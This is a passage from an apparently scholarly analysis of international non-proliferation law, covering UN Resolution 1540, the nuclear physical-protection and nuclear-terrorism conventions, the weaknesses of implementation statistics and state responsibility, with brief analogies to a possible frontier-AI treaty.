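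The later renewals are better evidence of acceptance. The Council extended the oversight committee's mandate in 2006, 2008 and 2011, and briefly in 2021 and 2022. In November 2022 it adopted Resolution 2663, unanimously, as the UAE Mission to the UN recalled, and renewed the mandate for ten years, until the end of November 2032. Nearly all governments have also reported to the committee. But the renewals weaken the claim that the resolution was a stopgap. The committee was to last "no longer than two years", and Pakistan hoped that new treaties would soon end the Council's exceptional role. States adopted a convention on nuclear terrorism in 2005, but no treaty has replaced the resolution.

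France replied that the Council sets the goals and each state chooses its own penalties, regulations and practical measures, which probably reassured most governments. This leaves parliaments real choices, but it also makes the duty harder to enforce, because a state with weak laws can say that it found them appropriate.

Practice since 2004 has made it very difficult for a state to argue that Resolution 1540 does not bind it. But the Council could not necessarily impose similar duties for other technologies. A similar resolution on frontier AI would need at least the acquiescence of the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, because either could veto it.

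### The Committee and its experts

Paragraph 4 set up what is now called the 1540 Committee. It consists of the Council's 15 members and takes decisions unanimously, so any member, even one that holds a seat for only two years, can block a decision. France presented this in 2004 as the best guarantee that the Committee would treat states fairly.

A Group of Experts, with nine posts, examines states' reports, helps to keep the matrix that records each country's measures, and visits governments that invite it. In the year to November 2025, the group visited four states to help with their voluntary plans to carry out the resolution.

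The Committee depends on what states tell it. Paragraph 4 called on them to report within six months on what they had done or intended to do. Because the reporting clause uses "calls upon", a state that has never reported is probably not in breach for that reason alone, though it may well be in breach of paragraphs 2 and 3. A state could file a report before it had passed any law. Britain and the United States said in 2004 that they did not expect complete implementation by the time of the first report.

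Paragraph 7 recognises that some states lack the lawyers, experience or money to comply. They can ask the Committee for assistance, and it passes the request to governments and organisations that have offered to help. The Committee revised this system in November 2024 to share requests and deliver help more quickly.

The resolution provides no penalty for a state that does nothing. The Committee cannot impose one, so the Council would have to adopt a separate decision, which any permanent member could veto. The Council has never punished a state merely for lacking the laws that paragraph 2 requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for suspending a member's rights, although its parties have not used it for missing legislation either. Resolution 1540 has the stronger legal basis, but in practice both rely on reminders, visits and training.

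### The record up to 2026

The table combines figures from the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) with later figures from *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

| Item | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| States that have filed a first report | 185 of 193 | March 2026 |
| States with a national point of contact | 157 | March 2026 |
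| Voluntary action plans | 48, from 39 states | November 2025 |
| Offers of assistance | 46 states and 20 organisations | November 2025 |
| New requests for assistance | 5 | January to November 2025 |
| Experts in post | 6 of 9 | March 2026 |

Mozambique's first report brought the number of states that have reported to 185, the United Nations said during the Committee's 2022 review, and that number has not changed since. The Committee wrote again to the other eight states in September 2025. Some of the reports are old. Liberia's last one dates from 2013, and UN staff discussed an update with its officials in April 2026.

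States made only five requests for help in most of a year, compared with 66 sources of assistance, but this doesn't show that few states need help. The Council recognised in 2022 that many still did, and a government can't ask for the right help until it knows what its laws lack.

The Committee carried out comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022 (1540 Committee, 2025). The 2022 review focused on how far states had put the resolution into effect. The chair said in November 2025 that the review had found significant progress, but that full implementation remained "a long-term task".

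The main weaknesses appear to lie in the controls under paragraph 3. Speaking for Britain in March 2026, MacNaughtan said in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* that export and trans-shipment controls, enforcement, and lists of sensitive goods with both civilian and military uses still needed strengthening. UNODA figures for South-East Asia, where Khan's network had found its factory, support her on exports. Only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the regional association, had national export control laws by 2026, more than two decades after the Council required every state to control its exports.

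Disputes within the Council have slowed the Committee's work. The 2025 chair took office only on 29 May. Members rejected six versions of that year's work programme and never agreed on one. Britain, as vice-chair, wrote a single draft for 2026 that avoided the contentious subjects, and the Committee adopted it with minor changes. The Committee still had no chair in mid-March 2026, so the United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, gave the annual briefing.

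The argument is mostly about the experts. A no-objection procedure lets any one Committee member block their proposals. The United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less closely. Russia wants them under strict direction and accuses others of trying to expand the experts' role. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. MacNaughtan repeated the complaint in March, telling the Council that "unwarranted objections" had continued to keep them from events on regional and thematic questions. The objections have limited this work but not ended it, since the Committee took part in 26 outreach events in 2025, three fewer than in 2022.

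Three of the nine expert posts were vacant in March 2026, and the vacancies were still causing delays when UNODA published its newsletter in June. Cuts in UN staff have also slowed translation. These delays matter because the Committee must complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027. In December 2025 it agreed on a paper to guide the review. It then began to update the matrices and asked states to send new information by the end of May 2026. MacNaughtan wants the review to produce clear recommendations and to direct support to the states that need it most. Every member of the Committee, including Russia and the United States, will have to agree to any such recommendations.

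## Nuclear security conventions, which combine protection of materials with criminal law

Resolution 1540 requires every state to protect nuclear material physically but does not define adequate protection. Two treaties set more detailed rules for the states that join them. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, amended in 2005, requires states to guard civilian material and punish those who steal it. The 2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (the "nuclear terrorism convention") deals mainly with crimes.

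Guarding existing stocks of material is more useful against nuclear weapons than against chemical ones. Aum Shinrikyo could make sarin from chemicals it bought, but enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes large industrial plants. A private group that wanted a nuclear bomb would almost certainly have to steal the material or buy it from someone who had stolen it.

### From international shipments to civilian sites

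In the 1980 text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Security* (2026), the duties to protect material apply only during international transport, from when a shipment leaves the sender's facility until it reaches the receiver's. An annex sets three levels of protection. At the highest level, which covers shipments of 2 kilograms or more of plutonium, only people whose trustworthiness has been checked may enter the storage area, and escorts must watch the material throughout the journey. A party may not export nuclear material without assurances that the material will be protected at the required level during transport.

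After delivery, protection was left to the receiving state. The criminal articles, however, covered domestic material from the start, so a party had to be able to prosecute a worker who stole plutonium from a laboratory, even though the Convention did not require it to guard the laboratory.

The Convention's original focus on transport had some justification. About 55% of the thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material recorded since 1993 took place in transit, according to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures reported by Environment Africa Magazine (2026). Many of those thefts probably involved industrial or medical radiation sources, which the Convention does not cover. But a thief could also take material from a reactor or fuel plant, and an attacker could sabotage either facility without taking anything.

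The 2005 Amendment extended the duty of protection to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to civilian nuclear facilities. Article 2A of the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* requires each party to protect material against theft, protect material and facilities against sabotage, and be able to find and recover anything stolen. Each party must also have a legislative and regulatory framework for physical protection and a competent authority to implement it.

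Article 2A lists twelve Fundamental Principles, which parties must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Principle C calls for inspections, effective sanctions, and licences or another form of authorisation. Under Principle D, the regulator should have enough money and staff and be independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. Under other principles, the state should assess the current threat, match protection to the danger of the material, and use several layers of defence.

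A party without any regulator therefore clearly breaches the Convention. If a party has a regulator with too few inspectors, other governments would have to show that the party could reasonably have done more. The same weaker wording applies to the licensing system because it appears only in the principles, even though a regulator could hardly control private operators without one.

Neither version applies to material that a state uses or keeps for military purposes. The Amendment's preamble leaves responsibility for such material to the state that possesses it and records an "understanding" that the state will protect it stringently.

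### The licence holder's prime responsibility

Principle A makes the state entirely responsible for its system of physical protection. Principle E adds that the state should ensure that licence holders, such as the companies that operate reactors or ship fuel, have "prime responsibility" for carrying out the protection. The two principles are compatible because the operator answers to its regulator for fences, alarms and staff checks, while the state answers to the other parties for the whole system. The state therefore cannot excuse an inadequate system by pointing out that a private company ran the plant.

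This rule requires more of companies than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A chemical firm mostly has to report what it makes and let inspectors in, but a nuclear licence holder has to provide security every day. The rule suits activities where the operator knows the site best and controls who enters it. An AI treaty could divide responsibility the same way and require developers to protect their models' parameters against theft, though parameters can be copied without anything going missing.

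A failure of this kind occurred at Doel, a Belgian nuclear power station run by the private company Electrabel. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from the turbine of the Doel 4 reactor. The turbine overheated, the reactor shut down automatically, and the unit did not return to service until December. The damage exceeded €100 million. Investigators suspected someone with authorised access but never publicly identified the culprit. A contractor's technician with a security clearance had also worked at Doel before leaving to fight in Syria in 2012.

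The company and the regulator introduced more cameras and a rule that nobody could enter certain areas alone. Later that year, Belgium invited a team of foreign security experts through the IAEA. In 2016, after terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels raised wider fears about nuclear sites, soldiers were guarding Belgian plants, and the government later gave the task to an armed police unit. Principle E thus leaves some security work to the state, because a private operator may lack the legal power to run intelligence checks or use armed force.

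The sabotage probably would not have been an offence under the Amendment, even if it had been in force in 2014. The offence against facilities requires harm, or a likelihood of harm, from radiation or radioactive substances, and the turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. Prosecutors would have had to rely on ordinary Belgian criminal law.

In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a contractor-run military site in Tennessee, and reached the outside of the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found that some cameras had been broken for months, that guards had become used to false alarms, and that federal officials had relied too much on the contractors' own assurances. The guard company lost its contract, and the department cut the operator's fee and later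 replaced the operator. The Convention did not cover Y-12 because the material there was military, so the United States owed the other parties no explanation under the treaty.

Private operators also made voluntary pledges to improve their security at industry summits held alongside the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016. NTI (2025) found that these pledges "appear forgotten" and judged that the industry still had much to do to make security principles part of corporate practice.

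### Crimes under the two conventions

The 1980 Convention requires parties to punish theft, robbery and embezzlement of nuclear material, threats to use it to cause serious harm, and demands for it backed by force. It also covers unauthorised possession or use of the material, but only if this causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage to property. The Amendment added sabotage, organising others to commit an offence, and moving nuclear material into or out of a state without lawful authority. The speaker in a briefing published by Parliamentarians for Global Action (2024) described the Amendment as the first instrument to make nuclear smuggling a standalone offence.

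The nuclear terrorism convention began with a Russian proposal in 1998, according to Atomic Archive's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (2005)*. It covers a wider range of material, including the caesium and cobalt sources that hospitals and factories use, as well as any device that could spread radiation. But it is narrower in that most of its offences depend on the offender's purpose. Under Article 2, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2019), possessing radioactive material is an offence only if the person intends to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. Using the material or damaging a nuclear facility is also an offence if the aim is to coerce a person, an organisation or a state.

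| Conduct | 1980 Convention | With the Amendment | Nuclear terrorism convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of civilian uranium for resale | Offence | Offence | Not an offence by itself |
| Smuggling of civilian uranium | No separate offence | Offence | No separate offence |
| Theft of a hospital's caesium source for scrap | Not covered | Not covered | Not an offence by itself |
| Possession of caesium to build a dirty bomb | Not covered | Not covered | Offence |
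| Release of radiation from a civilian reactor in order to kill | No separate offence | Offence | Offence |

Someone who steals a caesium source to sell as scrap metal may do great harm without committing an offence under either treaty. National theft law will usually apply, but the treaties' duties to cooperate and extradite will not.

Neither treaty expressly requires states to hold companies criminally liable. The nuclear terrorism convention requires states to prohibit illegal activities by "persons, groups and organizations" that knowingly finance or assist its offences, wording that could cover a company. The provisions on arrest and extradition, however, make sense only for human beings. Similar provisions in an AI treaty could apply to a fugitive executive or engineer but would have little effect on the firm itself.

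### Jurisdiction, and the duty to extradite or prosecute

Both treaties require a state to have jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory, on its ships and aircraft, or by its nationals anywhere. The nuclear terrorism convention also lets a state claim jurisdiction in other cases, such as when the victim is one of its nationals or the offender attacked one of its embassies. Under both treaties, a state must also be able to try a suspect who is merely present on its territory if it does not extradite them.

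Suppose a technician steals 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a private fuel plant in country A. She is a citizen of country B, and the police find her with the uranium in country C, where she hoped to sell it. All three countries are parties to the amended 1980 Convention.

Country A must notify the other states that appear to be affected as soon as possible and try to recover the uranium. It must have jurisdiction because the theft took place there, and so must country B because the technician is its citizen. If the circumstances warrant it, country C must detain her or otherwise make sure she remains available, and must notify the other two without delay.

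Country A then asks for her extradition. If the two countries have an extradition treaty, the Convention adds nuclear theft to the offences that treaty covers. If they have no treaty and country C's law requires one, country C may choose to use the Convention as the legal basis for extradition. Other conditions in country C's law still apply, such as a constitutional ban on handing over its own citizens. Country C cannot refuse solely because the technician says she acted for political reasons, but it may refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe country A wants to punish her for her religion, ethnic origin or political opinions.

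If country C does not extradite her, it must pass the case to its prosecutors "without exception whatsoever and without undue delay". The prosecutors may still drop the case for lack of evidence, much of which will be at the plant in country A. Country A must supply the evidence it has. The states must also ensure that the uranium is returned. The Convention does not give either country A or country B priority if both want to try her.

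The nuclear terrorism convention would probably not apply if the technician only wanted money. If she knew that her buyer was planning an attack, she might be guilty as an accomplice or for contributing to a group's crime. The convention's duty to extradite or prosecute is almost identical to the one in the amended Convention, but it adds that prosecutors must decide as they would for any other grave offence. Both treaties bar states from refusing extradition on political grounds alone.

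Time limits on prosecution can still leave a suspect neither extradited nor tried. According to the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*, Costa Rica declared that it could not try a suspect if extradition was inappropriate and the limitation period had run out.

In 2012 the International Court of Justice interpreted a similar clause in the Torture Convention. Belgium had sued Senegal for failing to try or extradite Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad. The court held that the clause obliged Senegal to prosecute Habré, with extradition as an alternative, so Senegal should have acted without waiting for an extradition request. That reasoning probably applies to the nuclear treaties too. Both treaties allow disputes to go to arbitration or the court, but a state can opt out when it joins, as China and India did under the nuclear terrorism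 convention.

### How guidance and peer review fill out the treaties

The principles call for several layers of defence but don't specify details such as the height of fences or who should monitor cameras. The IAEA supplies much of that detail in its Nuclear Security Series, whose thirteenth volume contains non-binding recommendations on the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities. Article 8 of the nuclear terrorism convention comes closest to making states follow them, since it requires states to "make every effort" to protect radioactive material, taking relevant IAEA recommendations into account. A state that ignored the recommendations would struggle to show that it had made every effort, but one that considered them and chose another method could comply.

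Recommendations can become binding by other means. A national regulator may write them into an operator's licence, or a supplier may make them a condition of trade. American export rules, for instance, require buyers of nuclear material to provide protection at least comparable to the IAEA's recommendations. At the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, 35 countries promised to meet the intent of the recommendations and to host peer reviews, but this political commitment was not legally binding.

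Guidance is also easier to update than a treaty because parliaments do not need to ratify the changes. In 2011 the IAEA published its first update since the attacks of September 2001, and it is now working on a second, as The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports. Representatives of 49 countries attended a 2025 meeting of the committee that oversees the series, according to WNTI's *Chair’s report* (2025), which lists four of the main documents as under revision. The disadvantage of guidance is that parliaments are not required to adopt it.

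Peer review is also voluntary. A government may invite a team of foreign experts through the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The team compares the country's laws and practice with the Convention and IAEA guidance, usually visits one or more sites, and recommends improvements in a confidential report. Neither the IAEA nor another government can order a mission, so a state with something to hide can avoid review by not requesting one. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) counted five IPPAS missions in the year to June 2025, too few to supervise all the parties regularly. In the same year the agency helped 13 countries, including Uganda, Viet Nam and Yemen, to develop nuclear security laws and regulations.

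States have accepted much stricter arrangements for safeguards, the accounting and inspections through which the IAEA checks that civilian material does not go into weapons. The NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The most likely reason for the difference is that safeguards address other countries' fear that the government itself may cheat, so its word is not enough. By contrast, a government normally wants to stop thieves and can expect other governments to believe that it does.

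Secrecy is another likely reason. A report on gaps in a fence could help an attacker, and both nuclear security treaties let states withhold information if disclosing it would endanger their security or the protection of material. Secrecy cannot explain the whole difference, because safeguards inspectors also handle sensitive information under confidentiality rules. States with nuclear weapons had a further reason to resist compulsory reviews, since they did not want foreigners to learn how they guarded their military sites.

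Relying on states to secure their own nuclear material is open to challenge. A state may want to prevent theft but lack the money or competence to do so, and uranium stolen there could be used in an attack elsewhere. Other countries therefore have as much reason to want a check on its security as on its peaceful intentions. Parties to the 1980 Convention must send the IAEA their implementing laws, but the Convention gives no one the power to inspect whether operators follow them.

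### Eleven years to bring the Amendment into force

States adopted the Amendment on 8 July 2005, and it entered into force on 8 May 2016, almost eleven years later. The nuclear terrorism convention, adopted in April 2005, took a little over two years to do so. It needed only 22 states to join, while the Amendment needed two-thirds of the parties to the 1980 Convention.

That target rose as more states joined the Convention. There were about 110 parties in 2005, so two-thirds would have been about 75. By 2016 the required number was 102, according to *CPPNM Amendment to Enter Into Force Next Month* (Tabirian, 2016). A state that joined the Convention without accepting the Amendment could therefore make the target harder to reach.

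Domestic procedure took up much of the time. Britain presented the Amendment to Parliament only in July 2009, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009) notes that Britain had not yet ratified it. The US Senate approved ratification in 2008, but Congress did not pass the necessary criminal law until June 2015, partly because of a dispute over the death penalty. The United States then ratified both the Amendment and the nuclear terrorism convention within months. By contrast, it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention before it could make companies comply.

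Pressure from the Nuclear Security Summits appears to have helped bring the CPPNM Amendment into force. In late February 2016, the amendment still needed eleven ratifications (Schneidmiller, 2016, *IAEA Chief Presses for CPPNM Amendment Entry Into Force*). A document from the last summit, held a few weeks later, listed eight new ones, including Pakistan's (The NEWS, 2016, *Nuclear materials*). Nicaragua completed the total in April. The summit seems to have given several governments a deadline, though summits may mainly persuade governments to finish work they have already begun.

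In mid-2025 the IAEA counted 165 parties to the Convention and 138 to the Amendment. The Amendment binds only states that accept it, so the other 27 parties have no duty under the Convention to maintain a regulator or protect their domestic facilities. The nuclear terrorism convention has at least 120 parties, according to a United Nations list whose latest entry is from October 2022. The list shows that Malaysia, where a factory made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, had signed but not ratified that convention, and that Pakistan had done neither.

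The parties to the amended Convention held their first review conference in Vienna in 2022 and concluded that the treaty remained adequate. Hiroshima for Peace notes that the national statements are not public, so outsiders cannot easily test that conclusion. It does quote China's account of its own record, which cites regulations from 1989 and later laws on national security and nuclear safety.

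The Convention requires only one review conference after the Amendment takes effect, and a majority of parties must request any later one. A majority has requested a second, which will meet in Vienna in April 2027. In EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), the European Union encouraged all states to join the Convention, its Amendment and the nuclear terrorism convention.

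## What implementation figures measure and what they miss

The OPCW's 2025 report counts Yemen among the 130 parties whose laws against chemical weapons cover all seven initial measures, although the Yemeni government lost its capital to the Houthi movement in 2014 and can hardly enforce such a law there. Sudan, Mali and the Central African Republic, which have all had long armed conflicts, are also among the 130, while peaceful, well-run countries such as Andorra, Iceland and San Marino have only partial laws. These entries may all be correct, because they record what a country's laws contain and not whether it can enforce them.

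### Who fills in the tables

The OPCW's count starts from a yearly questionnaire that governments fill in, though staff review legal texts in some cases. By July 2025, the OPCW counted seven more parties as having legislation than had supplied any of the text, so for at least seven it relied on the government's own report. A penalty counts if the law provides for it, whether or not a court has ever imposed one.

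The 1540 Committee's matrix depends less on self-assessment. The Committee's experts fill in a long list of fields for each country using its national reports and other official information, including published laws. One column covers the legal framework and another covers enforcement, but the enforcement column mostly lists penalties and responsible agencies, not cases. The Committee warns that a mark in a field does not mean the state has fully met the obligation, and that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. The number of marked fields may rise because a parliament passed a new statute or because the experts found an old one they had missed.

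VERTIC's lawyers read the law most closely. They compare a country's statutes, provision by provision, with a standard list of treaty requirements, so they can notice when a definition is too narrow or a ban does not cover assistance. By contrast, Form E of the biological confidence-building measures only requires a government to mark "yes" or "no". Even a careful legal survey goes out of date when parliament amends the law, and it does not show whether anyone applies the law.

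Independent indices cover more than statutes. For the NTI Nuclear Security Index, published since 2012, researchers score countries on their regulations, treaty membership and wider conditions such as corruption and political stability. They work from public sources, so a government that publishes its security rules may score better than one that keeps equally strict rules secret. They do not test guards or alarms, so they could not have detected the broken cameras at Y-12, the American uranium site that three activists entered in 2012.

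The Peddling Peril Index, from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, ranks about 200 countries and territories on their export controls. It scores enforcement separately from legislation and uses public evidence such as known smuggling cases. The ranking depends on a judgment about how many points a good law is worth compared with a good customs service.

| Measure | Who decides the entry | What earns credit | Is enforcement observed? |
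|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW count | The government, with queries and some legal review by OPCW staff | A legal provision for each listed measure | No |
| 1540 matrix | The Committee's experts | A law or other official measure relevant to each field | Mostly penalties and agencies on paper |
| Biological Form E | The government | A "yes" in the box | No |
| VERTIC survey | VERTIC's lawyers | A provision that matches the treaty requirement | No |
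| NTI Nuclear Security Index | Researchers using public sources | Regulations, treaty membership and national conditions | Not at individual sites |
| Peddling Peril Index | The institute's researchers | Laws, commitments and signs of enforcement | In part, from public cases |

### The fall in industrial declarations

In 2013 the OPCW recorded 177 parties as fully able to make the initial declarations on their industrial facilities. Making these declarations requires a law that compels companies to supply the data, but only 142 parties had any implementing legislation that year. So at least 35 of the 177 had no such legislation, unless they relied on other laws that the OPCW did not count. In 2019 there was still a mismatch, with 180 parties recorded as able to make the declarations and 160 with legislation.

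Most of the later fall came between the 2019 and 2020 counts, when the figure for initial declarations dropped from 180 to 163, according to the OPCW's 2020 report. The OPCW had introduced an online reporting platform in February 2020, and its staff were reviewing the laws of parties whose answers had changed. The numbers for the other industrial measures, such as inspectors' access and the protection of confidential information, fell by only three to five parties each. By 2025 those had all risen above their 2019 levels, while the figure for initial declarations had fallen further, to 159.

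Neither repeal nor a general correction of mistakes explains why this figure fell so much further than the others.

The 2013 baseline may count states as having the legal power to make a declaration simply because they had made one. OPCW (2013) reported that seven of the 188 parties had not sent their initial declarations by the end of 2012, so 181 had sent at least something. The baseline lists 177 parties with full legal powers and four with partial powers, also 181 in total. A state with no chemical industry can declare that it has nothing to report without passing any law. The match is suggestive but inexact, since three parties had sent incomplete declarations and four had partial powers. By the end of 2013, the number of parties that had sent nothing had fallen to five of 190, according to OPCW (2014).

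The Secretariat gives a more general explanation, attributing inconsistent answers largely to poor record-keeping in national governments, along with staff turnover and a lack of technical expertise. An official who inherits the questionnaire may not know which laws other ministries administer, or why a predecessor marked a box. In 2020 the Secretariat concluded that self-assessment was "not the most effective means" of collecting the information.

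Both explanations may be true, but they imply different trends. If the 2013 figure counted declarations sent, the number of states with real legal powers over their companies has probably risen since, even though the published figure fell by 18.

### Corrections within a steady total

The number of parties with all the initial measures was 119 in both 2019 and 2020, but four parties had changed category. The Gambia and Niger had been listed as having complete laws and turned out to have none. Slovakia had reported in 2018, after a review of its legislation, that its criminal law did not cover nationals abroad. In 2020 it was again listed as having complete laws, apparently because the earlier answer was an administrative error. Of the four, only Chile moved because it had passed a new law.

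Annual changes in the total therefore reflect both legislation and record-keeping. OPCW (2019) described "steady progress" when it reported a total of 119. The total then fell to 118 in OPCW (2021) and rose to 122 in OPCW (2022). It rose by six to 128 in the 2023 figures (OPCW 2024), stayed there the following year and reached 130 in 2025. Samoa moved from partial to complete legislation in 2025, after the Secretariat improved its contacts with Pacific governments. Mauritania had a complete law in the 2020 list, but by 2025 it had only a partial one and was working on a new draft.

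When a party does not reply, the OPCW generally repeats that party's previous status. It received only 53 replies in each of 2014 and 2015, so more than 130 entries each year were repeated from earlier years. The OPCW's 2024 report recorded 140 replies, the most ever, but only 14 of the 29 parties with no reported legislation had replied.

The entries are also most likely to be out of date in the regions with the most gaps. In the 2025 round, all 29 parties in the Western European group and 20 of 23 in Eastern Europe sent updates, compared with 23 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 36 of 56 in Asia and 30 of 52 in Africa. Missing replies can make the total too low or too high. A state that has passed a law but not reported it still counts as having none, and a mistaken entry, such as the one Niger once had, can remain until somebody checks it.

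The online platform makes such mistakes easier to find because it shows officials what their government reported before. It may also lead busy officials to copy last year's answer. Parties sent 40% of their 2025 submissions through the platform.

### What predicts a complete law

Poor countries with small civil services have more gaps in their laws, and the obvious explanation is that they lack capacity. A 2011 statistical study in *International Studies Perspectives* by the political scientist Douglas Stinnett and three colleagues supports this. They tested several explanations for why states adopt export controls of the kind Resolution 1540 requires, and linked weak controls largely to a lack of state capacity. They studied the controls that governments had adopted, so the result does not show whether capable states also catch more smugglers.

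A country's income is an imperfect guide to whether it has complete chemical weapons laws. Burundi and Madagascar, two of the world's poorest countries, have complete laws on the 2025 list. Kuwait, Bahrain and Brunei are rich but have only partial laws, and the Bahamas has reported none. A rich government may have enough lawyers but give the bill low priority.

A recent attack does not reliably lead to legislation either. Iraq, where Islamic State used chemical weapons, moved from a partial to a complete law between 2020 and 2025. Syria, where both the former government and Islamic State used them, still had no reported law in July 2025. The Syrian government that fell in December 2024 had its own reasons to avoid scrutiny, and two countries are too few to test whether fear of attack leads parliaments to legislate.

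The OPCW runs its assistance programme on the assumption that help with drafting will lead to legislation. In 2020, 74 parties lacked a complete law, and the OPCW recorded what stage each had reached. Comparing that record with the 2025 list shows how many of the 74 had completed their laws by then.

| Stage in July 2020 | Parties | With a complete law by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft before the legislature | 5 | 2 |
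| Draft awaiting government approval | 63 | 8 |
| No draft begun, or no information | 6 | 2 |

Only 12 of the 74 states finished within five years, and having a draft inside a ministry was a poor predictor of finishing. The groups at either end of the table are too small to compare with confidence. At least 8 of the 12 already had partial laws in 2020, which suggests that legislating on the subject is easier for a government that has done it before.

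Most bills seem to get stuck in ministries. By 2020 some drafts that OPCW staff had helped to write were more than ten years old, and work on them had to start again. Some governments had also decided to cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in a single law under Resolution 1540. The OPCW found that this slowed them considerably, because more ministries had to agree.

The OPCW cites Chile as a success of its assistance. Chile hosted a regional forum on legislation in 2017, took part in the programme for influential visitors in 2018 and adopted its law in the year to July 2020. But Chile, like the Marshall Islands, may have been ready to legislate anyway. To measure the effect of the assistance, a researcher would need to compare similar governments that did and did not receive it, for instance by allocating places on an oversubscribed programme by lottery.

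### Whether the law changes conduct

It is harder to tell whether a complete law leads to inspections and prosecutions, or whether it keeps dangerous material from people who would misuse it. Recorded cases are ambiguous, because a country that finds more illegal shipments than its neighbour may have more smugglers or better customs officers. A new export law may also raise the number of recorded offences, because it makes some previously lawful trade illegal and gives officials a reason to look for it. Private attacks with chemical weapons are so rare that a law could greatly reduce the risk without visibly changing the number of attacks.

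An auditor can avoid some of these problems by trying to break the rules. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to hold radioactive material. The investigators received the licence within 28 days and altered it to remove the limit on quantity. Suppliers then agreed to sell them gauges containing radioactive material. The investigators dropped a second application to a state regulator after officials there said they would visit the premises before issuing a licence.

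Both regulators had a licensing law, so they would have scored the same on a count of legal provisions. Their test results differed because of the site visit. A single test of this kind cannot give a failure rate for the whole country, but repeated tests could, and they would show whether a reform had worked. Repeated testing requires an auditor independent of the regulator, which many states do not have.

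Routine inspections provide some evidence about practice under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United Nations reports that the OPCW had carried out 4,007 industrial inspections in more than 80 countries by September 2019. A successful inspection shows that the government could get inspectors into a declared plant and that the company cooperated, but not that a prosecutor could win a case against an owner who broke the law.

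### Small states with no chemical industry

Of the 74 parties without complete laws in 2020, 23 were small island developing states, and only four of those answered that year's questionnaire. The OPCW acknowledged that these countries have no large chemical industries and trade little in chemicals, but argued that full implementation would be impossible without them. That is true by definition if full implementation means a complete law in every party, but it does not show how much an incomplete law in Tuvalu, for example, adds to the danger of a chemical attack.

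The better arguments for including small states concern shipping and trafficking. A state with no chemical plant may still register ships, and the Convention's ban must cover places under a state's jurisdiction as well as its territory. The Marshall Islands has one of the largest ship registries in the world and had no implementing law until September 2025. The Bahamas also has a large registry. Traffickers can register a front company in a small country, move goods through its port or hide a suspect there. If that country has not made the conduct a crime, its police may be unable to search a cargo or hold the person responsible, and a request for extradition may fail because many states extradite only for acts that are crimes under their own law.

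But staff time and money are limited. An OPCW lawyer who spends a month on a bill for an island with no chemical plants cannot spend that month on a country that has them. The island's parliament has to put the bill ahead of other business, and its police may never use the law. If the OPCW had inspected industry in little more than 80 countries by 2019, its inspectors had never visited a plant in most of the states that are party to the treaty. A policy aimed at reducing risk would concentrate on states with large industries, busy ports or active armed groups, and help those states enforce their laws.

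The objection is stronger for supervising industry than for the criminal ban. The OPCW's criteria already excuse states without declarable plants from the rules on inspections, and a model statute can supply most of the remaining text. The ban also has some value even if police rarely use it, because another state may need it as a basis for legal cooperation.

Some of the 36 parties with partial laws deserve more attention than either side's usual examples. Trinidad and Tobago is a major exporter of methanol, an organic chemical its plants make in quantities far above the Convention's thresholds. Kuwait and Bahrain have petrochemical industries, and Nigeria has a large domestic market and armed groups on its territory. All four still lack at least one of the basic measures, and the OPCW's total counts each missing measure the same as one in Andorra.

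A targeted policy also depends on knowing in advance where the capability is. Before Khan's associates ordered centrifuge parts in Malaysia, few people would have listed the country among those able to supply a nuclear weapons programme. Suppliers who want to avoid controls have a reason to look for places that regulators consider unimportant.

Frontier AI is more concentrated than the chemical industry, with most of the leading developers in the United States and China. The number of parties to an AI treaty with complete laws could therefore reach 150 while the largest developers remained unregulated. The share of the world's frontier training compute covered by licensing laws would be a more useful figure but harder to obtain, since companies would have to disclose their compute and someone other than their own government would have to check it. It would also need frequent revision, because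 developers can rent or build data centres in countries that had none when the treaty's drafters decided which states mattered.

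## When a state is responsible for private conduct it failed to prevent

Suppose a chemist makes nerve agent in a country that never passed a law against it, and a buyer uses it to kill people in a neighbouring country. The chemist did not act for the state, so the neighbour cannot treat the killings as that state's attack. But it can hold the state responsible for failing to pass the law, and perhaps for ignoring signs of what the chemist was doing.

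The general rules come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) took note of them but left open whether governments should turn them into a treaty. Although governments have not done so, the International Court of Justice treats many of the articles as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when its action or omission breaches an international obligation.

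The articles also set the rules of attribution, which determine whether an act counts as the state's own. Acts of ministries, police forces and other state organs count. Private acts generally do not, unless the state directed or controlled them or later adopted them as its own. Licensing a company does not by itself make the company's conduct attributable to the state. But if a ministry fails to supervise the company, the omission is the ministry's, and the state is responsible for it if the state had a duty to act.

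### What the court has expected of states

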